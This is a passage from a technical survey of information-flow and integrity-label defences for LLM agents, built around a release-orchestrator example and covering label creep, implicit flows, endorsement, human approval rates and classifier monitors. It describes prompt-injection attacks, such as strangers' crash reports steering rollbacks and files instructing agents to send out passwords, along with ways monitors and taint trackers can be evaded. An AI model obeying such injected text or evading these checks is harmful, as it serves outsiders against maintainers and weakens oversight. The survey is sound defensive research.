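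Current tools often label data less finely than these designs. A Microsoft prototype can attach a separate label to each argument of a tool call. But the labels that GitHub's server returns in that prototype cover whole results, so a stranger's text and a maintainer's reply in the same result share one label. FIDES could hide the stranger's text and show the reply only if the server labelled them separately.

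### Subagents whose labels fall on their own

A quarantined model can only answer questions, but many jobs need a subagent that can search, open several pages and decide which to read next. Zhou and colleagues' language-based agent control supports such subagents. In their system, ELBA, an agent acts by writing a program in Haskell, whose types record what effects a program may have. A type checker rejects any program that could have effects the policy doesn't allow. The program may itself call another agent, so an orchestrator can write a few lines, get a result and delegate the next part without planning the whole task in advance.

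For integrity labels, ELBA uses an existing Haskell library called LIO. Every running computation has a current label, which changes as it reads. A function called toLabeled gives part of the program a label of its own:

1. The High orchestrator calls a subagent inside toLabeled.
2. The subagent reads a public page and drops to Low. It keeps its tools, but any tool that requires High now refuses its calls.
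3. The subagent returns its reply in a sealed value with a Low label. The orchestrator is still High.
4. The orchestrator can pass the sealed value to a tool that checks its label, or open the value and drop to Low.

Because the reply has its own integrity level, the subagent can still deliver it after dropping to a lower level, which programs in early LOMAC's pipelines could not do. The subagent is also bound by its parent's policy, so the orchestrator can add stricter limits but cannot grant permissions that the orchestrator lacks.

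Types can also stop a model from inventing a value, which labels on incoming text cannot do. Zhou and colleagues built a bibliography agent that may output only records of a special type, which only a lookup in a publication database can create. The model can sort and select records but cannot compose one. None of the agent's 925 citations were false, compared with 19 of 1,002 from an ordinary agent with web search. The release orchestrator could similarly accept a version number only from a lookup in a package registry. It might still choose the wrong version, but if the registry is accurate, it could not choose one that doesn't exist.

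Garby and colleagues go further and make the conversation with the model part of a programming language, LLMbda. The conversation has a label, like any other value. A program can clear the conversation or fork it, which makes a temporary copy. To use a Low subagent, the program forks the conversation, clears the copy, sends it the page, takes the reply and discards the copy. The main conversation never receives the page, so its label stays the same. If the program later sends the Low reply to the main conversation, that conversation becomes Low.

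The program can also skip the clearing step. The subagent then starts with everything the orchestrator has read, which may help it understand the job. Integrity rules allow this because High data may flow to a Low subagent, though secrets in the conversation would need separate protection. A programmer can thus set up Willison's separation of the two models for each job, without having to build it into the whole system.

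LLMbda also labels the code that a model writes. A program that a model produces after reading Low text runs at Low, and tools can stop it by asserting that their inputs are High. Garby and colleagues used the proof checker Lean to prove that these rules guarantee a form of noninterference. If two runs differ only in their Low inputs, their High results have the same probabilities, except for differences in how often the program fails to finish. The theorem concerns probabilities because a language model may give different replies to the same prompt.

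They also put a bound on the exception. Let d₁ and d₂ be the probabilities that the program fails to finish with the two sets of Low inputs. The total variation distance between the two distributions of High results is then at most

(d₁ + d₂) / 2.

If the program fails to finish 2% of the time with one page and 4% with another, the distributions can differ by at most 0.03. When the program always finishes, Low inputs do not affect High results.

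Biba's T3.2 covers reads and writes between agents and files, while this theorem covers every operation inside a program, including code that the model writes during the run. For integrity, the theorem applies only to programs that never deliberately raise a label. Like T3.2, it also depends on correct labels at the sources. The tools in the Randori agent are simulations written in LLMbda, and Garby and colleagues list the connection to real external tools as a limitation.

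### Jobs that depend on what the text says

Opaque references are enough when the orchestrator can decide what to do without knowing the content. Costa and colleagues define this precisely. Let D be the set of possible states of the data, and S(d) the set of action sequences that complete the task when the data is in state d. The task is data independent if

⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all d in D,

which means that at least one sequence works whatever the data turns out to be. In this definition, a sequence may contain references in place of values.

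The summary jobs are data independent, because the orchestrator fetches the comments, has them summarised and posts the result, whatever the comments contain. The version jobs are also data independent. Their difficulty is the Low argument, and reading it wouldn't help the orchestrator. The rollback job is data dependent, because no sequence is correct in both cases. Every correct sequence includes a rollback if the release crashes, and none does if the release works.

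How common such tasks are depends on the kind of work. Costa and colleagues classified the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for agents. Only 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks were data dependent, compared with 43% of the Slack tasks and 44% of the banking tasks. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

A plan fixed in advance can handle some data-dependent tasks, because it can contain branches. CaMeL's privileged model could write "if the reports describe a crash, roll back the release" before anyone has read a report. The interpreter would then evaluate the condition, and the model would never see the reports. But strangers would still determine whether the rollback happens. To prevent that, the interpreter has to give the rollback call the condition's label, Low, so that the policy blocks it. Santos-Grueiro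 similarly requires authority for the decision to act as well as for the arguments.

Garby and colleagues found an extreme example when they ran CaMeL on a task to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. Before seeing the file, the privileged model wrote a complete program with a loop and a separate instruction for each tool, so that the file's contents could determine which tools ran. With policy checks switched off, an attacker who controlled the file got the agent to carry out an injected instruction. A fixed plan therefore protects the choice of action only if the plan doesn't leave that choice to the data it reads.

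Branches also require the planner to foresee the possibilities. A user may ask an agent to complete today's tasks from a to-do list, and the planner cannot write a branch for every possible task. Nor can it write one for every turn in investigating an unfamiliar bug, where the next thing to check depends on earlier findings. FIDES and ELBA allow an agent to read the data and continue with less authority. In ELBA, the orchestrator can instead give the whole investigation to a subagent, which reads the data and acts at Low while the orchestrator stays High.

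Neither option completes the rollback job, because its final action is privileged. FIDES allows a policy to accept a yes-or-no answer from the quarantined model because a single bit can hardly carry an injected instruction, but in this job that answer alone determines whether the rollback happens.

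## How labels fare when a language model rewrites the data

In an ordinary program, the code shows which inputs a result depends on. If a line adds x and y, the sum depends only on those two values. With a language model, any word in the context may affect any word the model writes, and nobody can reliably tell afterwards which ones did. *Kairos* (2026), a design for a monitor of agents' actions, calls tracking single values through a model an open problem, so it has to label everything an agent writes according to everything the agent has already read. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* likewise finds that a system can currently only assume that every input affected the output.

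That assumption is the minimum rule. It is safe, but it gives Low labels to text that no outsider influenced, and those labels accumulate.

### Labels that spread and labels that vanish

Suppose one in ten of the items that subagents read is Low, at random. A reply that draws on 20 items is then High with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A reply that combines three such replies is High about 0.2% of the time. Stored notes carry their Low labels into later sessions, until almost everything is labeled Low and the labels no longer distinguish anything. Security researchers call this label creep.

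Some of those Low labels are justified. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined prompts from open-source programs that insert values such as a user's query or a retrieved document. Between 12% and 14% of the inserted values had no visible effect on the model's output, so for a single call the minimum rule is correct for roughly seven values in eight. Unnecessary labels accumulate over repeated calls because later calls inherit them.

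The opposite error is to let a label go when the wording changes. In this chain, three agents each summarise the text before them:

| Writer | Text | Label if it follows the wording | Label if it follows everything read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | "4.2 wipes my settings on exit. Everyone should go back to 4.1." | Low | Low |
| First subagent | "Users report lost settings in 4.2 and advise going back to 4.1." | Low | Low |
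| Second subagent | "4.2 has an unresolved data-loss problem." | Doubtful | Low |
| Third subagent | "4.1 is the last stable release." | High | Low |

The last sentence could have come from a maintainer. It shares almost no words with the stranger's comment, but it gives an orchestrator the same reason to roll back the release.

Wu and Gong (2026), in *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment*, call this loss "semantic laundering". In their example, two rewrites remove a secret project name and leave only "Improved login security". They label text by its sources instead of its wording and give each output all the labels of its inputs, so rewriting cannot remove a label. On their benchmark of 200 scenarios, the F1 score (which combines the share of violations found with the share of alarms that were correct) fell from 0.95 to 0.53 when they stopped passing labels along. The 0.95 is not far above the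 0.89 that a detector would score by flagging every scenario, since 160 of them are attacks.

Their remedy is another form of the minimum rule, so it brings back label creep. Keeping every label eventually makes the labels useless, but dropping any requires somebody to judge which inputs had no influence on the output.

### Explicit and implicit flow

In an explicit flow, the agent copies or paraphrases data into one of a tool call's arguments. In an implicit flow, the data affects whether the agent makes the call or which tool it calls, and may leave no trace in the arguments. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines a flow as implicit if nothing from the source appears in the call's arguments, but rerunning the agent with the source's text replaced by neutral filler would make the call disappear or change its arguments.

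The rollback job contains such a flow. Suppose that the maintainers' instruction names both the release to watch, 4.2, and the release to fall back to, 4.1. When the orchestrator requests the rollback, both arguments come from that instruction:

min(il("4.2"), il("4.1")) = High.

A monitor that checks only arguments lets the call through, even though the call would not have happened without strangers' crash reports.

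Programming-language researchers cover this case with a program-counter label, which records the level of the conditions that led to the current step. *SPA* (2026), a system that checks an agent's whole plan before running it, combines this label with the labels of the arguments. In Biba's order, the rule is

il(step) = min(il(pc), il(x₁), …, il(xₙ)),

where pc is the program counter and x₁, …, xₙ are the arguments. This is the rule that stops the rollback in a plan with a branch, where pc takes the condition's Low label. For agents that decide as they go, the context plays the part of the program counter, as in the FIDES policies that check the call along with its arguments. *Flowsh* (2026), a command shell for agents that tracks information flow, uses the same kind of policy.

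Implicit flows also occur inside tools. *Trident* (2026), which separates an agent's planner from untrusted data, gives the example of an email search. An outsider who changes the body of one message can change which message the search returns. The sender's address on that message may be genuine, but *Trident* treats it as untrusted because the outsider helped determine which message was returned. A search of the release project's public comments has the same weakness, even if it returns only comments by maintainers.

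*Trident* gives the planner a budget for how much untrusted information it may learn while planning, instead of accumulating integrity labels on the planner's decisions. This avoids label creep and limits an outsider's total influence, but it works badly for the rollback job, because the single bit that decides the job uses almost none of the budget.

Garby and colleagues point out that FIDES's confidentiality guarantee ignores control flow that depends on data, and that leaks through it "can be made efficient". A program could test each character of a secret against the alphabet and write down the letter that matched. It would reproduce the whole secret, one bit at a time, without copying any part of it into an argument.

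The leaks through exceptions and timing that CaMeL's designers described are side channels, which carry information through a program's behaviour instead of its values. An outsider can also use such a channel to prevent an action. For example, a stranger might post a malformed crash report that makes the program fail before it reaches the rollback. A monitor checks the calls an agent makes, so it can't check a call that an outsider has prevented.

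*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for agents' long-term memory and proves separate theorems for arguments and for decisions. The first property, Action Integrity, requires every argument that reaches a sensitive tool to be either a value the user typed or one the user confirmed, byte for byte, for that tool. This alone is not enough for the rollback job, because a maintainer typed both "4.2" and "4.1". A system could satisfy Action Integrity completely and still let strangers decide whether to roll back.

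Reasoning Integrity closes this gap. Take two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂, with the same starting state, user inputs, randomness and schedule, but with any differences at all in their untrusted content. Let DT be the record of everything the system displayed to the user for confirmation, including the user's decisions. Let Beh be the agent's sequence of memory operations, tool calls and replies. Then

DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) ⇒ Beh(ρ₁) = Beh(ρ₂).

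Crash reports can change what the orchestrator does only by changing something on the display. The proof doesn't depend on how the model works internally, because the agent sees untrusted content only as opaque references until somebody confirms it. Jiang and colleagues checked both theorems in Lean, a proof checker, for the single-user case. Like strict integrity, this approach protects the orchestrator's reasoning by keeping Low text out of it, but the protection depends on how good the confirmations are.

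### Estimating which inputs mattered

When a model must read High and Low text together, Biba's theorems still hold for the rewritten text only if its label is no higher than that of anything that influenced it. The minimum rule, which gives the output the lowest label among its inputs, always meets that condition. Researchers who want fewer Low labels try to identify which inputs influenced the output, but each time they overlook the influence of Low text, untrusted content is labeled High.

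*Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui et al., 2025), first released in 2024, is an early attempt to pass on only the labels of inputs that were influential in producing the output. One version of the method retrieves passages into the prompt, and another uses a model that predicts text from its nearest stored examples. The baseline used introspection to predict the output's label. In an agent setting, the method assigned a more permissive label than this baseline in over 85% of cases. That figure doesn't show how often the more permissive label was correct. The risk is that the method misses an input that influenced the output and assigns a label that is too permissive.

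A test that removes one input at a time can miss the cause of an action when inputs repeat the same content. Suppose that two strangers post the same false crash report, and the orchestrator rolls back. If an analyst removes either report, the orchestrator still rolls back because of the other, so the test would suggest that neither report mattered, although together they caused the rollback. An attacker can easily create this situation by posting the same thing twice. Xu and colleagues measured the effect by adding two extra copies of a value to a prompt. They scored each method by how often it ranked an input that mattered above one that didn't, where guessing gives 50%. Removing one input at a time scored between 93% and 97% without the copies, and between 54% and 69% with them.

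Cai and colleagues' tool, NeuroTaint, looks for influence after the agent has finished. It builds a graph from the agent's log, linking untrusted sources to consequential tool calls, and keeps the links when text passes through memory into a later session. For each call it then runs two kinds of check:

1. It compares the source with the arguments. It looks for a marker string planted in the source, then for shared wording, then for similar meaning, and finally for similar meaning in short stretches of the source.
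2. If it finds no match, it asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the call had the source contained neutral text.

NeuroTaint uses the comparisons to detect explicit flow and the question to detect implicit flow. Cai and colleagues tested it on 400 scenarios from 20 agent frameworks. Half of the scenarios contained a real flow. NeuroTaint missed 13 flows and raised 16 false alarms, for an F1 score of 0.928. It found 37 flows in the 40 scenarios that required the question about neutral text.

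Their comparison with FIDES, which scored 0.522, is harder to interpret because they used FIDES as a detector that looks for known paths between tools. It raised no alarms on four of the frameworks, which account for 40 of its 92 misses. FIDES's own rule makes every call from a Low context Low, so it should raise too many alarms within a session rather than miss flows.

In seven of NeuroTaint's 13 misses, repeated rewriting had pushed the similarity below the threshold, as could happen in the chain of summaries. Most false alarms came from outputs that resembled the source only because they shared its topic, or that the model could have written from general knowledge. An attacker could try to cause misses by choosing claims that remain useful after heavy paraphrase. He could also try to inject instructions into the model that answers the question about neutral text, since that model reads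 the agent's original history. NeuroTaint resembles Biba's audit variant, but uses an estimate instead of the minimum. Because it works from finished logs, it can help maintainers find a bad deployment but cannot stop one.

### Graded labels

High and Low leave no room for a page that affected a reply slightly. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests soft labels, which would record how much information each output carries about each input, but it reports no test of them. *GIF* (2026) gives one way to compute such a quantity. It considers a small random disturbance, U, to the model's internal representation of one stretch of input, and measures the mutual information

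I(U; Y)

between that disturbance and the output Y. The value is zero if the output reveals nothing about the disturbance, and it grows as the output becomes more sensitive to that stretch. A policy can then require a check whenever the flow into a privileged action is large enough.

Small changes to an input are a poor test of its influence on a confident decision. For example, a model may be nearly certain to answer "roll back" after reading crash reports. Slight changes to the reports don't change the answer, so the measured flow is close to zero, but replacing them with reports of a healthy release would reverse it. Xu and colleagues prove that this can happen with a simple model that chooses between two tokens. Its gradient, which measures sensitivity to small changes, was about 4 × 10⁻⁸ at a point where a larger change to the input flipped the output.

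Xu and colleagues found the same weakness in practice. Among the 20% of outputs the models were most confident about, their stronger adaptation of GIF ranked real influences above spurious ones between 63% and 75% of the time. They had to implement their competitors' methods themselves, but the proof gives an independent reason to expect this result. An orchestrator's privileged actions often depend on short, confident decisions, where this measure is least reliable.

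Xu and colleagues' own method, Sightline, records the attention from the output to each input in every part of the model. Attention is how a standard language model moves information between positions in its text. A classifier trained on labelled examples then decides which inputs the output used. Xu and colleagues set the cut-off so that, on average, the method misses no more than a chosen share of real flows. With that share set at 1%, Sightline removed 44% to 66% of the unnecessary labels on previously unseen programs, depending on the model.

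Sightline was also tested on an agent under prompt injection attack, with the share set at 5%. It removed half of the unnecessary labels, and a policy that blocked consequential calls with untrusted labels still stopped all 34 attack calls. The sample is small, so even if it were a random sample of future attacks, up to about 8% of such attacks could still get through, at the 95% confidence level.

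The 5% limit holds on average for calls that resemble those in the calibration set, but an attacker looks for calls that don't. Errors also accumulate along a chain. If each of three summaries has an independent 5% chance of losing its Low label, the label is gone by the end in about 14% of cases. Xu and colleagues state that better measurement cannot remove this limitation. They prove that an input can decide the output while receiving almost no attention, so a faint signal never proves that an input had no influence. Their guarantee is therefore statistical, whereas T3.2 covers every path.

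### Labels on single memories

The minimum rule is especially wasteful for long-term memory. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, describe a session that contains a user's preference, a private email and an excerpt from a web page. If everything the agent remembers from the session shares one label, the preference becomes both untrusted and secret. They propose labelling each memory separately:

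1. Divide the session into segments, each from a known source.
2. Extract the items that may be worth remembering.
3. For each item, decide which segments support it.
4. Search for the least restrictive label that still covers the support the item needs, allowing a small loss of usefulness.
5. If several labels qualify and none is less restrictive than another, keep them all as alternatives.

The preference then stays trusted and public, while anything from the web page stays untrusted. Zou and colleagues argue for this design but report no measurements, so it is unknown how many labels it would preserve or lose.

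They acknowledge that an attacker could blur the boundaries between segments and so obtain a label that is too high, an error that session-wide labels avoid. The boundaries are easiest to defend when they follow messages or tool results, which software can record as they arrive. Deciding what supports an item is harder. A stranger's page might lead an agent to remember one sentence from the maintainers, "deploy from the newest branch", and leave out the next, "once the tests pass". The remembered sentence is an exact copy of High text, so the method would label it High even though the stranger influenced what the agent selected.

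If a memory gets too high a label, Zou and colleagues rely on limits on what each tool may do. Those limits would stop a note-taking agent from deploying software, but not the release orchestrator, because deployment is part of its intended function.

Developers can keep Biba's guarantee and still get fewer Low labels if they divide the reading between subagents instead of estimating each source's influence. In the job with forty files of merged code and one public page, one subagent could read the files and another the page. The reply about the code would then be High, because the subagent that wrote it never saw the page. The developers have to divide the job before either subagent starts, and any answer that needs both sources is still Low.

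## Endorsement: when Low output may be trusted after a check

The version and rollback jobs fail under both strict integrity and the low-water mark, because each needs a privileged action that depends on Low data. To complete them, somebody has to deliberately let Low data affect a High object. Biba's ring policy makes the reader responsible for this. A subject may read anything and keep its level, but it must itself check what it reads.

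### The ring policy

Biba named the policy after the protection rings in the hardware of Multics, the operating system he was working on. The policy has only two axioms in the MITRE report.

| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| A3.4 | s modifies o ⇒ il(o) ≤ il(s) | A subject may change only objects at its own level or below |
| A3.5 | s₁ invokes s₂ ⇒ il(s₂) ≤ il(s₁) | A subject may start or signal only subjects at its own level or below |

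The ring policy has the same rules for writing and invoking as strict integrity, but it has no rule for reading. Levels also stay fixed, so theorem T3.2 no longer holds. A stranger's claim can then move from Low to High in one step. The High orchestrator reads the stranger's Low crash report, which no axiom forbids, and then rolls back the release, which A3.4 allows because High ≤ High.

Biba accepted this for flexibility, on the condition that the subject "must provide internal controls to validate observed data". Some form of program verification must then show that those controls work. This is trust in the Purdue lecture's most demanding sense, which requires the subject to produce good output from any data.

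An orchestrator that reads its subagents' replies without checking them follows A3.4 and A3.5 but doesn't meet Biba's condition. It keeps its full authority after every reply, and nobody has verified that its actions stay sound whatever a reply contains. Mao and colleagues found that orchestrators often followed a subagent that another had contradicted, which suggests that their actions don't stay sound. Any hierarchy that restricts subagents' tools but lets the orchestrator read freely has this design.

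Windows Vista also dropped no read down and kept only the ban on writing up, according to *Multilevel Security*, a chapter in Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering. Vista gave files one of four integrity levels and ran Internet Explorer at Low, so that a hijacked browser could not change system files. Anderson also criticizes Biba's model more generally, because real systems need some trusted subjects that override the rules and the model offers no effective way to protect or confine them. Under the ring policy, the orchestrator is such a subject, and a much larger one than LOMAC's system logger.

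### Certified procedures

In 1987 David Clark and David Wilson proposed an integrity model for business systems in which small programs do the checking. It divides data into constrained items, which the system must keep valid, and unconstrained items, such as user input. Only approved programs, called transformation procedures, may change constrained items. A procedure that takes unconstrained input must either make a valid change or reject the input, and someone must certify that it does so for every possible value. The person who certifies a procedure may not run it, and each procedure must log enough to reconstruct what it did.

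An endorsement can work in the same way. For the version jobs, a certified procedure could take the text that a subagent extracted from the public page and then:

1. reject anything except whole numbers separated by dots;
2. look the version up in the package registry, and reject it if it isn't there;
3. reject it if it is older than the version in use or has a known security hole;
4. return it with a High label and record the decision.

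Such a program is short enough for a maintainer to review line by line. A hostile page can only make it reject the input or accept one acceptable version instead of another. Nobody can certify a language model for every possible reply, so the orchestrator should call the program instead of doing the check in its own context.

Clark and Wilson's separation of duties matters more than usual here because the release orchestrator can merge code. If the checking program is stored in the repository that the orchestrator maintains, the orchestrator can change the check. The program and the list of jobs that may use it need to be stored where only the maintainers can change them.

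The rollback job is harder to check because a rollback is valid when the release actually crashes, and no program can establish that from the text of the crash reports.

### Low data must not control its own promotion

A sound checking procedure can still do harm if an outsider decides when it runs or what it protects. Askarov and Myers (2011), in *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity*, give the example of a service that holds new data until an embargo ends. Its code releases the data if the time of the request is past the embargo time. If the requester supplies that time, the condition guarding the release is Low, and an attacker can get the data early by giving a later time.

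One remedy they describe is to test the supplied time first, accept it only if it lies in the past, and endorse it after that. They call this pattern checked endorsement. Their rules also allow an endorsement only in a trusted control context, a requirement that they call crucial. In Biba's order, with pc as the program-counter label, the requirement is

il(pc) = High at the point of endorsement.

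The LLMbda language of Garby and colleagues handles the same case by limiting the result. According to *The LLMbda Calculus*, an endorsed value gets the level that the program asks for, or the level of the control context if that is lower:

il(result) = min(il(requested), il(pc)).

Suppose a public page claims that the maintainers have already approved version 2.4.1. An orchestrator reads the page, drops to Low and asks for the version number to be endorsed. The request comes from a Low context, so the number stays Low. Under the ring policy, the orchestrator would still be High and the endorsement would succeed.

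Randori, the agent that Garby and colleagues built, writes its endorsements into its program before it reads any outside data, so text in that data cannot add one. The model may still write more endorsements than it should, and they warn that overuse could let injections through. They compared versions of the agent with and without endorsement on banking tasks. With Qwen3.7-plus, the agent completed 36 of 48 runs with endorsement and 30 without. With MiMo-v2.5, it completed 31 with endorsement and 26 without. The samples are too small to be sure of the gain. None of their injection attacks succeeded against either version with these two models.

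Cecchetti, Myers and Arden (2017), in *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control*, showed that endorsement can be exploited even in a trusted context. In a sealed-bid auction, Alice sends her bid to an auctioneer, and Bob is not allowed to read it. But the labels let Bob's program compute "Alice's bid plus one" without revealing the number to Bob. The auctioneer endorses the result as Bob's bid, and Bob wins at the lowest possible price. Their remedy, transparent endorsement, allows a value to be endorsed only if whoever supplied it could have read it. Bob could not read a number computed from Alice's secret bid, so the auctioneer must refuse it.

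An agent that handles both secrets and strangers' messages can be tricked into helping a stranger pass a check. Suppose the orchestrator accepts urgent rollback requests from anyone who gives a code that the maintainers share, and the subagent that processes these requests can also look up the code. An injected instruction could make the subagent write the correct code into a stranger's request, which would then pass even though the stranger never knew the code. Transparent endorsement blocks this because the completed request contains something its supposed author could not have read.

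Transparent endorsement and a matching rule for secrets, which stops attackers from influencing what a program reveals, together give a property called nonmalleable information flow. Kanniwadi and Myers (2026), in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, proved what programmers gain from enforcing it. Let p be a program that passes their type checker, and A any attacker who can read its public data and change its untrusted data at will. Then there is a weaker attacker A′, who can act only where p endorses or reveals something, such that

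⟦p | A⟧ ≈ ⟦p | A′⟧,

meaning that the program behaves in the same way with either attacker. Reviewers can therefore concentrate on the places where the program endorses or reveals data. The proof, which Kanniwadi and Myers checked by computer, covers programs in a small language and not the inside of a language model. It is still a good reason to make every endorsement in an agent system an explicit step in ordinary code, since an orchestrator that silently believes a reply leaves reviewers nothing to inspect.

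### Replies from a fixed list

The simplest check accepts only replies from a fixed set of k values, so each reply carries at most log₂ k bits of information.

| Form of the reply | Possible replies | Bits at most |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| One of eight categories | 8 | 3 |
| One of 40 published versions | 40 | 5.3 |
| 200 characters from a 64-symbol alphabet | 64²⁰⁰ | 1,200 |

An instruction to deploy from another branch fits in 200 characters of text but not in a choice among eight categories. *The LLMbda Calculus* includes an agent that answers email and uses a quarantined model to categorize each message. Ordinary code maps the model's answer to one of a small set of tags, and the agent endorses that tag and uses it as the subject of its reply. The email's author can influence which tag is chosen but cannot write the subject line.

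Some commercial products now offer a version of this. Archestra's *Guardrails*, a beta feature for controlling agents' tool calls, lets an agent hand a risky page to a subagent that must reply in a strict JSON format. According to Archestra, injected instructions cannot get back to the agent this way, so an agent that receives a well-formed reply keeps its level of trust. That holds if every field is a number within limits or a choice from a list. If one field accepts 200 characters of free text, the reply can carry 1,200 bits and the format provides very little protection.

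The bits also add up over several questions. An orchestrator that asks 20 yes-or-no questions about a page can receive any of 2²⁰ combinations of answers, or about a million. If it keeps asking questions and bases each one on earlier answers, it can eventually learn whatever the page's author wanted to tell it. Failures also carry information, so a subagent that may answer yes, answer no or crash has three possible outcomes, or about 1.6 bits.

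A reply in a fixed form contains none of the outsider's own wording, but it can still be false, and in the rollback job a false "yes" is enough to do harm. The bit count limits how many outcomes an outsider can choose between, but not how harmful each one is. Garby and colleagues report that FIDES's own evaluation was run with the option to accept such small answers switched off.

An endorsement should also be limited in scope. Santos-Grueiro's design lets a system validate untrusted evidence and release it in a fixed form, but the released value keeps the record of its origin and gains no authority for any other field or action. If a procedure has accepted "2.4.1" as the new version of a library, the orchestrator shouldn't later treat the same value as evidence about which of the project's own releases to deploy. Santos-Grueiro adds that the design doesn't make the validators complete, so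 a value can pass every test and still be wrong.

Maintainers can also limit what a single bit can trigger. A "yes" could start a High subagent's test run, or pause the rollout to more users until somebody has looked into it, instead of withdrawing the release. A false alarm then wastes some computing time or delays the rollout. Strangers can still cause that delay whenever they like, so the maintainers have to decide whether it is acceptable.

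### Approval by people

A maintainer who reads a crash report can judge whether it is plausible, which no format check can do. GitHub's integrity filter lets a maintainer promote a single item after judging it. According to GitHub Next, a maintainer approves an issue by adding a designated label or emoji reaction, and a comment by adding the reaction. A disapproving reaction overrides any approval, and the block list overrides both.

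Such an approval shows that somebody with authority over the project has seen the item, but it may not show much more. In GitHub Next's sample settings, the labels that promote an issue include "triaged", and the reactions include a heart. A maintainer might use "triaged" only to mean that the issue is in the right queue, or a heart to thank a stranger for a detailed report, but either one also raises the text to a level that agents treat as trustworthy. A label used only for endorsement would be safer. The approval should also apply to one exact version of the text, because people can edit GitHub comments after a maintainer has reacted to them.

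How carefully people check is a separate problem, and the evidence is discouraging. By default, Claude Code used to ask users before running most commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are presumably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. To test for carelessness, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer.

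Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% once they had answered 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. People caught six of the 116 it missed, so having a tired human review what the classifier let through would have added very little.

The testers were working in a practice environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing the prompts with its own classifier. Maintainers reviewing their own project would probably do better. But the decline over a session is hard to dismiss, and it fits with how people treat less frequent questions. When Claude Code presents whole plans for approval, users reject 39% of them.

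For the release project, this is a reason to ask a maintainer one question about the rollback, with the evidence attached, rather than ask for permission at every step. But approval shows only that the maintainer accepts the action. If a dozen strangers have reported a convincing but invented crash, and the maintainer doesn't try to reproduce it, he may be as mistaken as the orchestrator would have been.

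Designers also differ on how long an approval should last. The system by Jiang and colleagues remembers a user's confirmation of a value for as long as it keeps its local copy of that value, so the user doesn't have to answer the same question again. But if a maintainer confirms version 2.4.1 today, that confirmation would still apply next month, even if somebody has found a security hole in it by then.

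*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* describes a stricter form of endorsement, in which the user's authorisation is a single-use token tied to the tool, the exact value, the amount, a random number and the time. If anything changes between the approval and the action, the token is void. Asking the user this extra question is worthwhile for privileged actions if they are rare enough that people keep reading the questions.

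### Agreement between independent sources

The same memory system accepts a value without asking the user if at least two independent trusted sources support it. Its rule for a consequential action has four steps:

1. Find the value that matters for security, such as the account that would receive a payment.
2. If no untrusted item in memory pushed the agent towards that value, allow the action.
3. Otherwise, allow the action if two or more independent trusted sources support the value.
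4. If they don't, allow it only with a fresh authorisation from the user.

Untrusted items never count towards the two, so a dozen strangers who all report the same crash contribute nothing. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* calls the use of such agreement to gain trust "manufactured corroboration". An exhaustive search of a small model of the system, with three memory slots and up to two sessions, found no way around the rule in its 3,270 reachable states. In tests with eight language models, no attack succeeded against the system, while attacks that disguised where a memory came from succeeded up to 68% of the time against other defences.

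A second source helps only to the extent that its errors are independent of the first's. If each trusted source wrongly supports a bad value 5% of the time and the errors are independent, both will be wrong together in 0.05² = 0.25% of cases. If the second source copies from the first, that figure is 5%, the same as with one source. Two subagents that have read the same public page are an extreme case, because they share a source and usually a model, and both replies are Low to begin with.

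The version jobs pass this test fairly easily. The public page lists version 2.4.1, and the orchestrator's monitor looks for that version in the package registry and the library's signed release records. If it appears in both, the page has only pointed to a fact already recorded in trusted sources. An outsider who controls the page can still supply a genuine but unsuitable version, so the certified procedure must still test for old and vulnerable releases.

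For the rollback, the trusted sources would have to observe the crash. They could be the project's own test machine and a known collaborator with different hardware. Their confirmations are probably the best evidence the orchestrator can get without waiting for a maintainer to investigate. Getting both is slow, though, and the second may never come if the crash affects only unusual hardware that no collaborator owns. An attacker who can silence one source can also block a rollback that users need.

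The four-step rule checks the action's value, so it can miss the implicit flow in the rollback job. If a stranger's report describes a crash but does not name a release to go back to, then on a literal reading of step 2 it has not pushed the agent towards any value, and the rule would allow the rollback without confirmation. To prevent this, the monitor must require corroboration for the condition "the release crashes" as well as for the numbers.

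The guarantee also assumes that the system knows which sources are trustworthy. An attacker must take over two trusted sources to endorse whatever he likes, unless he can forge the labels that record where an item came from.

### A model as judge

Developers who cannot write down what makes a reply acceptable may ask another model to judge it. If the judge reads the reply, it is reading Low data, so by the minimum rule its verdict is also Low. A verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" carries only one bit, so an attacker who influences the reply cannot pass text through the judge, but he can still write text designed to make the judge answer "safe".

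Claude Code's automated classifier avoids part of this problem by not reading what the agent has read. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier as a language model that checks the riskier tool calls before they run. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls. Anthropic also removes the agent's own prose so that it can't influence the classifier's decision for the worse. If an agent reads a file that tells it to send passwords to a website, the classifier doesn't receive the file, only the agent's attempt to send the passwords, which the user didn't request.

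A classifier that judges an agent's tool calls without reading the tool results follows no read down for those results. This isn't strict integrity, because the agent wrote the calls after reading the results, so the calls are also Low by the minimum rule. A hijacked agent could put persuasive text inside a command or script, and the classifier would read it. But this gives an attacker much less room than a whole web page, and whatever the agent writes there must also work as a command.

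This protection prevents the classifier from determining where a value came from. In Anthropic's example, an agent tries to cancel a job whose number the user never mentioned. The classifier cannot distinguish a number the agent found in a query result from one it made up. The same problem arises with a version number from a public page.

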